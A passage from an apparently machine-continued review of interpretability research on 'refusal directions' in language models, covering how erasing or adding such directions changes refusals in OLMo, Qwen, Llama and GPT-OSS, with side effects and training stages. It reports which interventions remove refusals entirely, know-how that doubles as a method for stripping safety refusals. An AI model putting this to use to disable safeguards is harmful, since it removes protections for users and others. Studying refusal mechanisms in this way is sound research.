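The harm and refusal directions can look separate or nearly identical depending on where researchers measure them. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm direction at the instruction and the refusal direction at a later position. When both were measured at the instruction, the similarity was 0.977, but this figure is nearly meaningless as evidence about the model because largely the same prompts defined both directions.

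### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse harmless requests, for example when a question lacks information or asks for something they cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, using 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 benign ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular.

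A similarity of 0.5 may reflect even less common ground than it suggests. Ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of benign prompts. Let a and b be the average streams for two kinds of refusal and c the average for the benign prompts, all measured from a common centre. If a, b and c are perpendicular and equally long, the similarity between the two directions is

(a − c) · (b − c) / (‖a − c‖ ‖b − c‖) = ‖c‖² / (2‖c‖²) = 0.5

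Two kinds of prompt with nothing in common would therefore score about 0.5, simply because both directions lead away from the same benign prompts.

Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect. As Joad and colleagues increased the amount added, the models refused more of the prompts they should refuse but also more of the ones they should answer, and this trade-off was similar for every direction. The style of refusal differed, from citing a policy to asking for missing details. The effects may be similar partly because the directions share a movement away from benign prompts.

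Erasing the directions gave different results. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusals much more broadly. One direction can therefore influence many kinds of refusal, but which kinds it influences depends partly on the prompts researchers average to compute it. The same concern applies to neurons selected using a single dataset.

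### A model that kept refusing

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, which gives researchers more places to look for a refusal direction. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes either measuring the residual stream at the end of the prompt or averaging it over the entire chain of thought.

Reblitz-Richardson tried both in GPT-OSS-20B, also a mixture-of-experts model, along with a third at the last token of the chain of thought. The table compares the end-of-prompt result with results for three chat models that don't produce a chain of thought. All figures are for held-out requests.

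| Model | Refusals that stopped when the direction was erased |
|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% |

The direction from the last token of the chain of thought stopped no refusals in GPT-OSS. The direction averaged over the whole chain stopped 88% of refusals, but only because the model became incoherent, so those cases do not count. Without a coherence check, the averaged direction would have looked almost as effective as the directions in OLMo and Qwen.

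Reblitz-Richardson tested three directions in GPT-OSS, each a difference of averages, and found that none removes refusal. This doesn't establish the paper's broader conclusion that no single direction does, because a search by gradient descent like Wollschläger and colleagues' might find one. The result also doesn't show how many neurons are involved, since a few neurons could write along several directions.

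A simpler possible explanation for Llama's low figure is that other layers supplied the signal instead. Reblitz-Richardson stopped only one layer in each of the three chat models from writing along the direction, while Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer.

### Putting directions through the same tests

Erasing a direction is a form of zero ablation, so the choice of replacement value matters here too. If the residual stream's component along r̂ averages 13 on harmful instructions and 3 on harmless ones, setting it to zero lowers it by 13 on a typical harmful instruction, past the harmless average. If the averages are instead 3 and −7, the gap is still 10, but setting the component to zero lowers it by only 3 on a typical harmful instruction and raises it by 7 on a typical harmless one, towards refusal.

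Replacing the measure with its average over harmless instructions avoids this problem. If refusal depends on how far the stream lies from that baseline, then refusal is an affine function of the stream, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Siu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marshall and colleagues as evidence for an affine account. Arditi and colleagues' test of adding r is unaffected, because adding r moves the average for harmless instructions to the average for harmful ones, wherever zero lies.

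Results in OLMo-3 show that the form of the intervention can matter a lot. Stopping one layer from writing along the refusal direction lowered refusals of held-out harmful requests from 57.5% to zero. But when Reblitz-Richardson instead set the whole residual stream's component along that direction to zero after one layer, 33 of 100 requests changed from answered to refused and 17 from refused to answered. Five random directions of the same length changed none. If the component is normally well below zero on harmless requests, setting it to zero would raise it, which could explain why the model refused more often. Other differences between the interventions could also explain this.

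In the original study of the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues separated their data more carefully than much of the work on neurons does. They used one group of prompts to compute the direction, a second to select it and a third to test it. Siu and colleagues were less strict and chose which layer to study by its results on the test prompts. This probably matters little for their main percentages, since any lucky choice of layer affects both the full intervention and the partial one.

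Directions can also lack specificity. Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing the difference-of-means direction in seven models lowered scores on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions by 3.0 to 8.3 percentage points, compared with only 1.8 to 4.4 points for a direction they had trained to preserve harmless answers. Part of what the difference-of-means direction captures is therefore not needed to control refusal.

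The damage was much greater in Phi-4-Mini. When Siu and colleagues erased the direction from every block before their chosen layer, accuracy fell by 22 points on general knowledge and 28 on school mathematics. Restricting the erasure to their selected blocks and to about half of the stream's entries reduced these losses to 2.0 and 1.4 points.

Erasing the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B had a more specific side effect. It lowered the model's accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while erasing random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. Reblitz-Richardson links this drop to the information that refusal depends on in each model. Patching only the part of the residual stream that represents moral content transferred 85% of the effect on refusal in Llama but 24% in OLMo, where refusal depended more narrowly on a signal of harm.

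### Training can narrow the signal

Refusal can become more or less concentrated during training. Reblitz-Richardson used released versions of OLMo-3 from different training stages to compare the refusal direction before and after the model learned to behave as an assistant. The base model already had a direction that distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but its cosine similarity to the final refusal direction was only 0.155. This is about twice the similarity expected from matched random directions, so the assistant's refusal signal was largely new.

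Reblitz-Richardson also compared how much the residual stream varied along each refusal direction with how much it varied along matched random directions. The base model's direction ranked at the 37th percentile, and the final model's ranked at the very bottom. Post-training had moved refusal into a part of the stream that otherwise varies little, which may help explain why erasing one direction disturbs so little else in this model.

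The token just before the reply is itself a bottleneck. If λ₁ to λₙ are the variances of the stream along its main axes, the participation ratio

(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

estimates how many dimensions are effectively in use. Ten equal variances give a ratio of 10, while one large variance and nine tiny ones give a ratio close to 1. At that token, the ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 in all four models, compared with more than 33 at the tokens of the text itself in the three chat models. Thousands of neurons and dozens of heads can still write into so narrow a channel, so the number of dimensions gives no estimate of the number of neurons.

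Training might also be able to spread refusal out. The contrast between GPT-OSS and the three chat models is some evidence for this, but they differ in size, architecture and training data as well as in whether they learned to reason before answering. A fairer test would compare versions of one base model trained with and without such reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson proposes training the attention heads that write refusal to draw on more of a model's moral knowledge, but leaves open whether this would make refusal harder to remove.
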